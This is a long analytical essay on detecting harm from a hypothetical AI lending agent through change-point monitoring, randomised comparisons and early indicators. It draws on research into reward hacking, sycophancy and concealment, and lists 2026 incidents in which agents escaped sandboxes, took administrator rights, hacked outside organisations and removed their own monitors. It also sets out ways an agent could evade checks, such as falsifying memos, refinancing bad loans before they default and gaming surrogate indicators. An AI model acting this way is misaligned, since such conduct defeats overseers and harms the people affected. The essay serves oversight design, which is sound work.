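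### Losses that move for other reasons

Real defaults cluster, although we have so far treated the random variation in each day's losses as independent. If a factory closes, its workers may default over several weeks, giving the lender a run of bad days that looks just like an agent starting to cause harm.

Suppose each day's losses have a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with each additional day of separation. Over long periods, the noise behaves as if it were √3 times as large, or about $17,300 a day, and the worst-case loss rises from $243,000 to about $421,000. If the lender didn't know about the correlation and kept its old threshold, the monitor it had prepared for $1,000 a day would give a false alarm about every 186 days. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an extension of CUSUM to dependent measurements that again achieves the shortest possible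 delay as false alarms become rare, but the lender would need to know the form of the dependence to use it.

The normal average may also change. If a mild recession adds $1,000 a day to the losses of every lender in the region, the monitor will raise an alarm after 243 days on average, just as it would for the $1,000 agent. An improving economy could cancel out the agent's damage in the figures.

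Even when the average is stable, the lender has to estimate it from past results. After 100 days of records, the estimate will typically be off by about $1,000 a day, which is as large as the harm the lender is trying to detect. Reducing the error to $300 would take more than three years of records. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, notes that most research fixes the frequency of false alarms under known starting conditions and then minimises the delay in detection. Mei reverses this by fixing the delay the owner will accept for a given change and then making false alarms as rare as possible. This may be easier to specify for a lender that knows what kind of harm it cannot tolerate but is unsure what normal results look like.

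A deceptive agent makes it even harder to establish what normal results look like. *Consensus-based Distributed Quickest Detection of Attacks with Unknown Parameters* (Zhang and Wang, 2018) studies a network of sensors in which attackers may add false data to some of the readings. The defenders know neither the true value that the sensors measure nor the size of the falsification. Zhang and Wang find that their version of CUSUM may not control false alarms in this situation, so they first learn what is normal from a period when nobody can tamper with the system. The lender could use its records from before it had an agent, but those come from a different economy and perhaps different applicants. If the agent has done harm since its first day, the lender has no clean period with the agent to compare against.

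A randomised comparison group solves much of this. Before anyone reads an application, the lender's software randomly assigns it to the agent or to a human loan officer. Both groups of applicants then come from the same population in the same week, so a recession or a factory closure affects them about equally. Its effect mostly disappears when the lender subtracts one group's average loss from the other's, leaving the difference between the agent's decisions and the officers', plus chance. The monitor can run CUSUM on this daily difference. The lender does not need any history to establish its normal value, which is zero if the agent is as good as the officers.

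Comparing the agent with the officers slows detection somewhat, because the officers' results are noisy too. If the lender divides its 200 loans evenly between them, the difference between the two daily averages has noise of about $100 per loan, while the agent's harm is $50 per loan. Detection then takes about 31 days instead of 10.5. But because the agent handles only half the loans, the total damage, including during the 90-day outcome delay, is about $605,000, compared with $1.0 million when it handled all of them.

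A smaller comparison group saves wages but makes detection much slower. If only 20 loans a day go to human officers, the noise in the difference rises to about $167 per loan and detection takes 65 days. The total damage, at $9,000 a day for 155 days, is about $1.4 million, which is more than with no comparison group. These figures assume that all the noise comes from individual borrowers. If much of it comes from shared events such as layoffs, the subtraction removes that part and detection will be faster.

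The comparison can reveal only that the agent is worse than the officers. If both rely on the same faulty credit data, both will lose money and the difference between them will stay at zero. The agent must also be unable to influence the random assignment, since it could otherwise pass its riskiest applicants to the officers and make its own results look better than theirs.

### Measurements that the agent can change

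Every calculation above also assumes that the recorded losses are accurate. If an agent can keep its bad loans out of the default figures, the harmful series looks the same as the normal one. The divergence D is then zero, and waiting longer produces no evidence. Zhang and Wang's method can use sensors secure enough that nobody can falsify them. The lender's closest equivalent would be the payment records of the borrowers' own banks, which the agent cannot edit. Those records would protect the lender against falsified data, but not against an agent that refinances a loan just before it defaults, because the old loan would correctly appear as repaid. To catch this, the lender would have to track each borrower's total debt across loans and restart the 90 days whenever the agent refinanced one.

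## Why does delay help a deceptive agent more than a faulty one?

A faulty agent has no reason to refinance a loan just before it defaults. If it approves about 20 bad loans a day because it misreads payslips, it will keep doing so whether defaults take 30 days to show or 300. A longer delay increases the damage because more bad loans build up, but it doesn't change how the agent behaves.

The delay can also change a deceptive agent's behaviour. Training can reinforce harmful conduct before any result arrives. The agent can choose conduct whose cost falls outside the period the lender measures, or put off the day the lender finds out.

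### Reward before the result

Liang and colleagues, whose chatbots earned higher ratings for worse advice, compared chatbots trained on early ratings with chatbots trained on late ones. In their simulated shop, a customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, chooses among three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Some chatbots learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave at the end of the conversation. Others learned from hindsight ratings, which the customer gave only after choosing a product and finding out whether it met the requirement.

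The researchers then tested one chatbot of each kind on 200 people in total. Participants rated the chatbot before and after the outcome, and buyers could then return the product. The true value of a choice was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
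|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that looked only at the first row would see no difference between the two chatbots. It also couldn't use the ratings in that row to find the bad conversations. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a customer's first rating and the true value of the choice, though they did find one for the other chatbot.

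A faulty chatbot that mixed up product features at random would sometimes deny that a suitable television had 8K resolution, which would probably lower its early ratings. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings instead falsely claimed that products met the customer's requirement, because doing so raised its score. The models were small by current standards and a single purchase is a simple case, but the direction of the errors comes from the reward, not the model's size.

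Much more capable models have also learned to cheat for reward. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI reviewed the models' training and reported in August that cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the library exactly and earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

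Reward may not have caused all of the rise in cheating, because models usually become more capable during training and may have become better at finding exploits. OpenAI also says that the vast majority of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version history, and that it is hard to separate cheating from a legitimate shortcut. But in the library case, reward did reinforce a clear exploit. OpenAI identified these forms of cheating only when it looked back after the incident, after training had already rewarded them.

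### Harm that the figures miss

An agent can also do harm that barely shows in the lender's figures. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training.

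The loan agent might similarly confine its bad lending to 2% of applicants, or four loans a day. At $500 each, these loans would do $2,000 of damage a day. With the noise and false-alarm interval from the last section, the lender would need about 111 days of results to detect this, compared with 10.5 days if the damage were $10,000 a day. If the lender tracked those four loans separately, the noise would fall to about $1,400 a day and it would detect the damage in about six days. But it would have to know which applicants to track, and running a separate monitor for each of several hundred possible groups would multiply its false alarms.

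A faulty agent can also fail a small group, for instance by misreading one bank's statements. But training pushes the deceptive agent's harm towards whichever group the score fails to protect.

In finance, harm can stay out of the figures completely until it is too late. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, ask whether investors who see only a fund's returns can tell a skilled manager from one with no skill. They prove that an unskilled manager can imitate the record of any skilled one, with a known chance of success. Leaving interest aside, a manager with $100 million who wants to report an extra return of 10% could do the following:

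1. Sell options that pay their buyers $110 million in total if the stock market falls below a certain level. The manager picks the level so that buyers will pay $10 million for the options.
2. Add the $10 million to the fund, which now holds enough to cover the whole payout.
3. If the market stays above that level, keep the $110 million and report a 10% gain.
4. If the market falls below it, hand the buyers everything.

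At that price, the chance of the payout is at most one in eleven. A ten-in-eleven chance of $110 million is worth $100 million on average, so the manager has added nothing. More generally, a manager who wants to multiply the fund by x in a year succeeds with probability at least 1/x, and the probabilities for successive years multiply. The chance of reporting an extra 10% for ten years in a row is therefore at least 1/1.1^10, or 38.6%. Until the crash, the returns are identical to those of a manager who really earns an extra 10% every year.

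A loan agent could do something similar by lending mostly to employees of one large factory. While the factory stayed open, these borrowers might default less often than others. The lender's running total of evidence would stay near zero, and the agent would outperform the human officers in a randomised comparison. If the factory closed, many of the loans would default at once. A deceptive agent would seek out such borrowers because the concentration improves its score every year until the factory closes, whereas the mistaken agent in the first section lent to a failing employer's workers unknowingly.

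### How far the hedge fund result applies to AI

Foster and Young point out that investors lose the same money to a con artist as to a gambler who sincerely believes in his skill, so their argument does not depend on the manager's intentions. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, since training can reinforce taking a hidden risk that produces good results in most years, whether or not the agent represents it as a risk.

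The exact probabilities do not carry over, because they rely on an options market in which a manager can buy or sell almost any chance of ruin at a fair price. A loan agent can take only the risks that its applicants bring, so it may not be able to imitate every good record.

The theorem also assumes that investors cannot see what the manager holds. A lender, however, can see every loan and could count how many borrowers share an employer. Foster and Young recommend transparency about strategies because no track record is enough on its own. But the lender has to know which concentrations to look for, and an agent that knew about this check could instead choose borrowers who work for the factory's suppliers.

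AI agents differ from fund managers most in how they can be penalized. The theorem covers contracts under which the manager can never owe money, but Foster and Young also consider a manager who must deposit an amount d and forfeits it after a crash. Let P be the total growth from extra returns and f the fee. A skilled manager could gain d(P − 1) by investing the deposit privately, so the contract is attractive only if f exceeds d(P − 1). An imitator earns f with probability 1/P and otherwise loses d, so the contract is attractive if f/P exceeds d(1 − 1/P), which simplifies to the same condition. Any deposit large enough to keep out risk-neutral imitators therefore also keeps out skilled managers.

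An AI agent has no deposit to invest elsewhere and cannot turn the job down, so developers can penalise it as heavily as they like during training. But the penalty helps only if the crash happens before training ends or if developers can simulate it.

Developers can also collect more than one track record. If 100 copies of an agent each took an independent one-in-eleven risk, about nine would crash in the first year, and the developers would soon understand the strategy. But if all 100 copies lent to workers at the same factory, they would crash together, so watching all of them would reveal no more than watching one.

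### Learning not to get caught

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that training tends to produce concealment by default when the reward depends only on what an agent visibly does or on what happens in the world. Such a reward can penalize lying only when the lie is caught. Because no overseer catches every lie, training rewards honesty inconsistently, but it consistently rewards obeying the rules except when a violation would go unnoticed. Byrnes expects capable agents to learn the second policy and extend it to much more serious deception than they practised in training.

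A hypothetical audit shows how this could happen at the lender. When the agent gives a risky applicant an ordinary loan, the first instalment is paid 80% of the time, and the agent earns a reward of 1. If the agent pads the loan with extra money, the first instalment is always paid. The lender starts auditing credit memos and replaces the reward with −1 whenever it catches a padded loan. It catches 20% of padded loans when the memo is honest, but only 2% when the agent falsifies the memo.

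| Conduct | Share caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loan | None | 0.80 |
| Padded loan, honest memo | 20% | 0.60 |
| Padded loan, false memo | 2% | 0.96 |

Before the audit, both kinds of padded loan earned 1. The audit makes open padding a losing strategy, but concealed padding still scores highest. If the agent ever tries a false memo while exploring, training will reinforce that behaviour.

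Williams and colleagues saw a similar shift in a booking assistant. When its booking tool failed, the assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because users who could not see the error gave better ratings. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was harder to detect than a false confirmation.

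OpenAI's review also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that automated graders would not detect their cheating. It found little evidence that models tried to fool human reviewers. This is roughly what Byrnes's argument would predict if the graders set the reward and the human reviewers did not. These models had learned to deceive a grader but not to hide from everyone, since they described their deception openly in their chain of thought, and none of the log tampering that OpenAI observed changed the records its monitors used.

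One reply to Byrnes is that monitors do not have to be perfect, as long as the agent cannot systematically gain from their mistakes. The audit example supports this, since concealed padding stops benefiting the agent once the lender catches more than 10% of it, or once the penalty is more than nine times the ordinary reward. Byrnes accepts that good monitors could keep a comparably capable agent from becoming very deceptive. But his claim is about what the agent would do if it were sure that nobody would catch it, and he thinks even a very good monitor teaches it only that such opportunities are rare.

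Another reply is that training should settle on "follow the rules" because it is a simpler policy than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes answers that reinforcement learning already produces complicated conditional habits when they earn reward. For example, a system playing Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue.

A third objection is that ordinary training on human ratings has not produced chatbots that plot to escape. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this partly to how little of the chatbots' ability comes from that training. His argument is about future systems that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about current agents. However, his narrower prediction that penalties can replace visible cheating with less visible cheating fits what happened to the booking assistant.

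An agent that conceals harm can lengthen every part of the exposure window. If it refinances each bad loan once, the default appears after 180 days instead of 90. The window grows from 105 days to 195, and the damage at $10,000 a day rises from $1.05 million to $1.95 million. If it spreads bad loans thinly, evidence takes longer to gather. A false explanation in its notes, such as a regional downturn, could keep investigators busy while the agent continues to lend.

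### Holding back the reward

The lender could try to remove the motive by withholding the reward until day 90. Liang and colleagues' hindsight chatbots are good evidence that this can work. Their training did not require a real wait, because a language model simulated each customer's decision and its outcome. Even a somewhat inaccurate simulation could help, because the chatbot's sales talk did not affect the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes.

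Economists have studied the same remedy for human employees. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) analyses when an employer should pay somebody whose work can be judged only over time. Waiting gives the employer more information, but an impatient employee values late pay less and so demands more of it. In an earlier version, Inderst and Opp (2019) derive a rule for employees who are indifferent to risk and have poor alternatives to the job. The employer should wait until the growth rate of its information falls to the difference between the employee's discount rate and its own.

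The rule applies, for example, to a loan officer whose loans produce their first default after a year on average if the officer was careful, and after six months if not. Defaults occur at a constant rate in both cases, so the probability of no default in the first t years is e^(−t) for a careful officer and e^(−2t) for a careless one. The model measures information as one minus the ratio of the careless probability to the careful one. Here that is 1 − e^(−t), or 39% after six months and 63% after a year. The best time to pay the bonus is after about 2.4 years if the officer's discount rate is 10 percentage points a year above the employer's, and after about eight months if the gap is 100 points.

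This model makes two assumptions that fit the loan agent badly. The first is that the employee acts only once, at the start, and cannot interfere with the evidence afterwards. Waiting then never leaves the employer worse informed, because the employer can ignore anything it learns later. But the loan agent keeps acting, so a longer wait also gives it more time to refinance bad loans. The second assumption is that the employer can commit to the contract in advance. A lender that replaces its agent every few months cannot credibly threaten the old model with a penalty next year.

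A hidden risk may also take longer to appear than anyone can practically wait. If the factory has a one-in-eleven chance of closing each year, the chance that it closes in a given 90-day period is only about 2%. Even a five-year wait would miss the closure 62% of the time. Foster and Young apply the same reasoning to a $100 million fund whose manager receives no bonus for ten years. They give an unskilled imitator's expected bonus as $43.3 million, but that is the bonus if the fund survives. Because the fund has only a 38.6% chance of surviving, the expected bonus is about $16.7 million, on top of yearly management fees. A later journal article, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that neither postponed bonuses nor clawbacks, which take back pay after bad results, will stop this kind of imitation without transparency about the manager's positions and strategies.

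Makarov and Plantin (2015) are more optimistic. In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, they propose long-term contracts that deter managers from taking hidden tail risk by moving payment dates in response to their cumulative performance. These managers have real skill and choose whether to use it, while Foster and Young's imitator has none. A loan agent that could lend well but finds cheating more rewarding is closer to the managers. Makarov and Plantin also find that gambling is more likely when a manager's skill can be applied on a larger scale, which is worrying for AI agents because developers can copy them.

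*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) finds that requiring banks to delay a manager's pay by a moderate amount reliably improves the manager's effort to manage risk only if the manager has good enough alternatives to the job. Very strict requirements backfire. An AI agent has no outside job offers, so neither finding transfers directly, but both give reason not to assume that a longer delay is always better.

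This all assumes that a distant reward influences the agent at all. In training, a late reward can still adjust the model, but the developers have to connect it to the right decision among thousands of others. It is less clear whether a trained model would behave differently now because of a reward or penalty it expects months later. One critic of Byrnes argues that training rewards cover only a limited stretch of time, so models should learn deceptive plans only if those plans pay off within it. Byrnes replies that an agent capable of foresight need not have such a limit. A ten-year-old can work towards a career decades away, even though he has never been rewarded over such a long period.

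If the critic is right, postponing the reward to day 90 would extend the period over which deception can benefit the agent. If Byrnes is right, short-term rewards offer little protection against an agent that can plan further ahead. The experiments are inconclusive. Williams and colleagues trained their models over up to ten steps of conversation and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. But the training was unstable, and they blame their technique. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-term training improve.

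### Agents that gain nothing from the wait

An agent that optimizes only its immediate score gains nothing from a long delay. Once a borrower has paid the first instalment, the loan can no longer affect the loan agent's reward, so the agent has no reason to refinance it or disguise the default. Its bad loans show up on day 90, just as a faulty agent's would. Before the researchers filtered its training data, the booking assistant behaved the same way. It falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded, even though they would probably find out eventually, because it was rated before then.

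Moving the reward to day 90 would give such an agent a reason to care what the default records show that day. Refinancing a loan on day 89, which earned nothing under the old scheme, would then earn reward. A lender that postpones the reward should therefore first make sure the agent cannot affect the later measurement, for instance by removing its authority to refinance its own loans.

A schemer might do no harm for years. It could approve 146,000 loans over two years as carefully as an honest agent would, and the default figures would be the same for both, however quickly they arrived. The lender would lose nothing during this time and would benefit from the good work.

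Whether the delay helps the schemer at this point depends on the kind of harm. If the schemer starts making bad loans, the lender again has to wait 90 days for the first defaults. If it sends the lender's cash to an outside account in one night, the loss may be obvious the next morning. The schemer would have relied on the authority it had earned through two years of good results, not on the 90-day delay. A strict daily limit on how much money it could move would reduce that loss, but measuring defaults faster would not.

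## Can early indicators stand in for late outcomes?

The lender's 90-day wait would matter much less if a measurement from the first few weeks reliably predicted defaults. Candidates include the first and second instalments, the borrower's bank balance and any new debts. Statisticians call such measurements surrogates. For decades, medical researchers and economists have studied when surrogates can replace a late outcome.

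### Predicting the outcome from several measures

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a single prediction of the late outcome. The lender could apply their method like this:

1. Take old loans made by human officers, whose final results are known, and fit a formula that predicts default from the early measures. The prediction is the surrogate index.
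2. Randomly assign new applications to the agent or to an officer, and wait a few weeks for the early measures.
3. Calculate the index for every new loan and subtract the officers' average from the agent's. The difference estimates the agent's effect on defaults.

The method needs two assumptions besides random assignment, called surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means the agent affects defaults only through the early measures. If two similar borrowers have the same early measures, knowing which one the agent served should not help predict who will default. Comparability means the early measures predict defaults equally well in the old loans and the new ones. The lender cannot test either assumption while it waits, because it has not yet seen how any of the agent's loans turn out.

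Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial had compared 4,405 participants with 1,040 people who were not eligible. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to recover this figure without Riverside's long-term results, using records from three other places to build the index.

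| Early data used | Estimate if the early effect simply continued | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, but the researchers knew that 18 months was enough only because they already had that result. The three-month estimate was far too low. Its standard error of 0.3 points did not reveal this, because a standard error measures chance variation and not whether the assumptions hold.

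The comparability assumption also failed their test, even with 18 months of data. The estimate may have remained accurate because an error that is the same for everyone cancels out in step 3. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

### The arrhythmia trial

An early measure can fail badly even without deception. Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, a risk factor for sudden death. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also saved lives.

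According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 75% of them, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

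The early measure had already improved in every patient who entered this comparison, so measuring heartbeats more accurately would not have helped. The drugs must have affected survival by some route other than the early measure, and the surrogacy assumption rules that out. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou et al., 2026) suggests that flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, which can set off dangerous rhythms in tissue that is short of blood. An index built from untreated patients would probably have predicted that the drugs would save lives.

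*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes how researchers can make this mistake when one study measures both the surrogate and the real outcome, but a later study of a new treatment measures only the surrogate. The lender would be in the same position if it had full results for its officers' loans but only first instalments for the agent's.

Reversals like this seem uncommon in ordinary product testing. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, most of whom did not consider reversals a widespread problem. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results 95% of the time. However, the experts also said that systematic evidence is scarce, largely because long experiments are expensive.

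Their exceptions include changes to content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that measure quality, including those aimed at clickbait. These users were more active than other users by most measures after one month, but less active after two years.

### What optimisation changes

Netflix's 95% is not a safe guide to an agent that searches for whatever raises its score. Sigerson and colleagues give an example they call metric gaming. A company finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. It then sends everyone a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day 7 but stops it from being a useful predictor of activity on day 60.

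The same thing can happen at the lender. Suppose in its old records 95% of borrowers pay the first instalment, and 2% of those later default. Of the 5% who miss it, 22% default. On a normal day with 200 loans, this gives the usual six defaults. Now suppose the agent pads the loans of 20 risky applicants. All 20 pay the first instalment, but four of them would have missed it without the extra money.

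| Per day's 200 loans | Ordinary lending | With 20 padded loans |
|---|---|---|
| First instalments paid | 190 | 194 |
| First instalments missed | 10 | 6 |
| Defaults predicted from first instalments | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Actual defaults | 6.0 | 8.5 |

At $4,000 per default, the prediction shows the agent saving the lender $3,200 a day when it is costing the lender $10,000 a day. Random assignment does not correct this error because only the agent's loans contain it, so subtracting the officers' average does not remove it.

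Using more measures helps somewhat. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks predict purchases for an informative advert but not for a clickbait one, and adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. The lender could add the second instalment to its index. But if it then rewarded the agent on the new index, the agent could learn to lend enough extra to cover both instalments.

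The harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends partly on how large its errors can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a score as the true value plus an error. Picking options with higher scores keeps improving the true value if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, it stops helping and can eventually make the true result worse. Lending looks more like the second case, because perfect lending could prevent at most six defaults a day, while an agent that games the index could cause many more.

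The agent's abilities also matter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising an imperfect measure, unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that, with a suitable measure, a sufficiently limited agent can improve on current performance. The lender could limit its agent to approving or rejecting loans, with fixed rules setting the amount. The agent could then no longer pad the amount, but it could still favour applicants who pay once and default later.

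*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) shows that when resources are limited, an early measure can lead to bad choices even if it always correctly indicates whether an action helps or harms. Suppose the lender can afford reminder calls to 100 of its 200 borrowers. In one group of 100, calls would produce ten more first instalments but prevent only one default. In the other, they would produce five more first instalments and prevent four defaults. A rule that maximises first instalments would call the first group and prevent one default, while choosing borrowers at random would prevent 2.5 on average.

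Optimising a well-built index can still work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared customer-targeting policies by their effect on revenue over 18 months. Optimising revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy, but optimising a surrogate index did better. This is encouraging for the lender, but *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) notes that almost all work on surrogates considers a single intervention followed by a delayed outcome. The loan agent, however, keeps acting after the lender takes its early measurements, and may refinance a loan before the final outcome is known.

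### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the model. Offline tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, people seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of helping them. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

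The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering and improves its test results.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

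The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came about three days after the rollout began, and the old version was fully restored about five days after it began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

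People noticed the flattery this quickly because they can recognise it by reading a reply. If the update had instead gradually made users more dependent on the chatbot, three days of monitoring would have been far too short to show it.

### Keeping some indicators out of the reward

The lender could reward the agent for first instalments and use second instalments only to raise an alarm. Training would then give the agent no direct incentive to influence the second instalment. A borrower who had spent the extra money would often miss that instalment, so the lender might notice the padding around day 60 instead of day 90.

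Coding tests offer some evidence for this approach. In *SpecBench* (2026), researchers showed AI coding agents one set of tests and held back another. Both weaker and stronger models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the hidden tests revealed programs that did not work properly as a whole. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one.

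Hidden tests also miss some cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports three cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found a shortcut that passed both the visible and hidden tests without solving the general problem. The loan agent might similarly pad a loan enough to cover the second instalment, even if it isn't rewarded for that.

A hidden indicator also loses some of its value each time the lender uses it to choose between agents. Suppose the lender retrains its agent until a version passes the second-instalment check. Only 10% of the versions are honest, and these always pass, while the check catches 90% of the others. Out of every 100 versions, ten honest ones and nine cheating ones would pass, so the version the lender finally uses would have a 47% chance of being a cheat. The lender should therefore investigate why a version failed before training another, and keep at least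 one indicator that it never uses to choose between versions.

### Checking indicators against real outcomes

Long-running holdout groups let a company check its early indicators against late outcomes. The randomised comparison with human officers would do this for the lender, as long as it followed both groups until the loans had had time to default. In the padding example, 97% of the agent's borrowers pay the first instalment, compared with 95% of the officers' borrowers, but 4.25% of the agent's borrowers default, compared with 3% of the officers'. With enough loans, the lender would see that the first-instalment rate had favoured the group with more defaults.

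Sigerson and colleagues consider at least some long experiments essential, because a company cannot validate a surrogate index without them. But they also describe several limits. Companies usually stop an experiment early if its effects are very large, so long experiments provide little evidence about severe harm. An index that works for one kind of change may also mislead for another. And if the lender updates its agent every month, a year-long comparison will mix the results of 12 versions. The lender could keep one version unchanged all year, but it would then be testing an agent it no longer uses for most of its loans.

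The lender can also recheck the indicator as outcomes arrive. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between the rewarded measure and the true reward over a moving window. The correlation should stay near 1, and a drift towards zero or below is a warning.

Individual loans need a different standard, because even in the lender's old records the correlation between missing the first instalment and defaulting is only about 0.26. The padding reduces it to about 0.15, so a lender that checked only whether the correlation was still positive would miss the problem. The default rate among borrowers who paid the first instalment shows the problem more clearly, rising from 2% to 3.7%.

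The lender can use its early data while it waits. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses early signals as imperfect evidence about the long-term result. The lender could likewise give first instalments some weight, and reduce it if a growing share of the borrowers who paid them went on to default.

But each recheck covers only loans at least 90 days old, so if the agent began padding loans today, the indicator would look healthy for the next three months.

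## How long did discovery take in the agent incidents of 2026?

The lender has to wait three months for evidence because borrowers take that long to default. When AI agents broke into the computers of several outside organisations in 2026, the outcome delay was close to zero because the agents' actions left records straight away. Developers still took from nine days to at least six months to learn what their agents had done.

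In the table, "correct interpretation" is the date when the developer knew that its own agents were responsible. Unknown dates are blank.

| Incident | First harmful action | First alert | Correct interpretation | Stop | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an internal package store | June 26 | June 27 | July 5 | July 5 | August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 19 | July 20 | July 13 (by Hugging Face) | July 21 |
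| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | April | | July | | July 30 |
| Anthropic model enters a fourth organisation's systems | January | | August | | By September 10 |
| OpenAI agents access an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | | August | | September 10 |
| Suspected AI agents try to hack Canada's national archive | May 28 | | | | September 28 |
| Meta model hacks another company | | | | | August 6 |
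| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July 18 | | | | October 9 |
| Anthropic model tries to plant malware in a code repository | Summer | | | | October 23 |
| OpenAI agent turns off security alerts | October 3 | | | | October 20 |
| OpenAI agent removes its own monitor | | | October 6 | | October 20 |

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI runs many agents at once during training and testing. Each works in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it apart from other agents and, in many tests, off the internet. The agents could still download software from an internal package store, and OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to that store. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and they gradually came to use the store as a message board.

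By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. But on July 5 and 6, about 40 days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance.

On June 26, agents gave themselves administrator rights over the store. They were taking part in ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about network scanning. The responders' diagnosis was mostly right. They traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The alert may not have seemed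 urgent because a hacking test produces suspicious network activity even when it is going well.

The agents kept their access for another eight days. Late on July 4, their heavy use of the store crashed it, and an alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised administrator account. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known flaws blocked. Testing resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store, less than 47 hours after it came online.

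The responders had fixed the flaws in the store but left the agents' behaviour unchanged. The agents kept looking for ways around any obstacle, and some ran on a model trained while the earlier message board was active.

By July 10, the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials left exposed in a public dataset. They first obtained confidential information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11. By 16:07 they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

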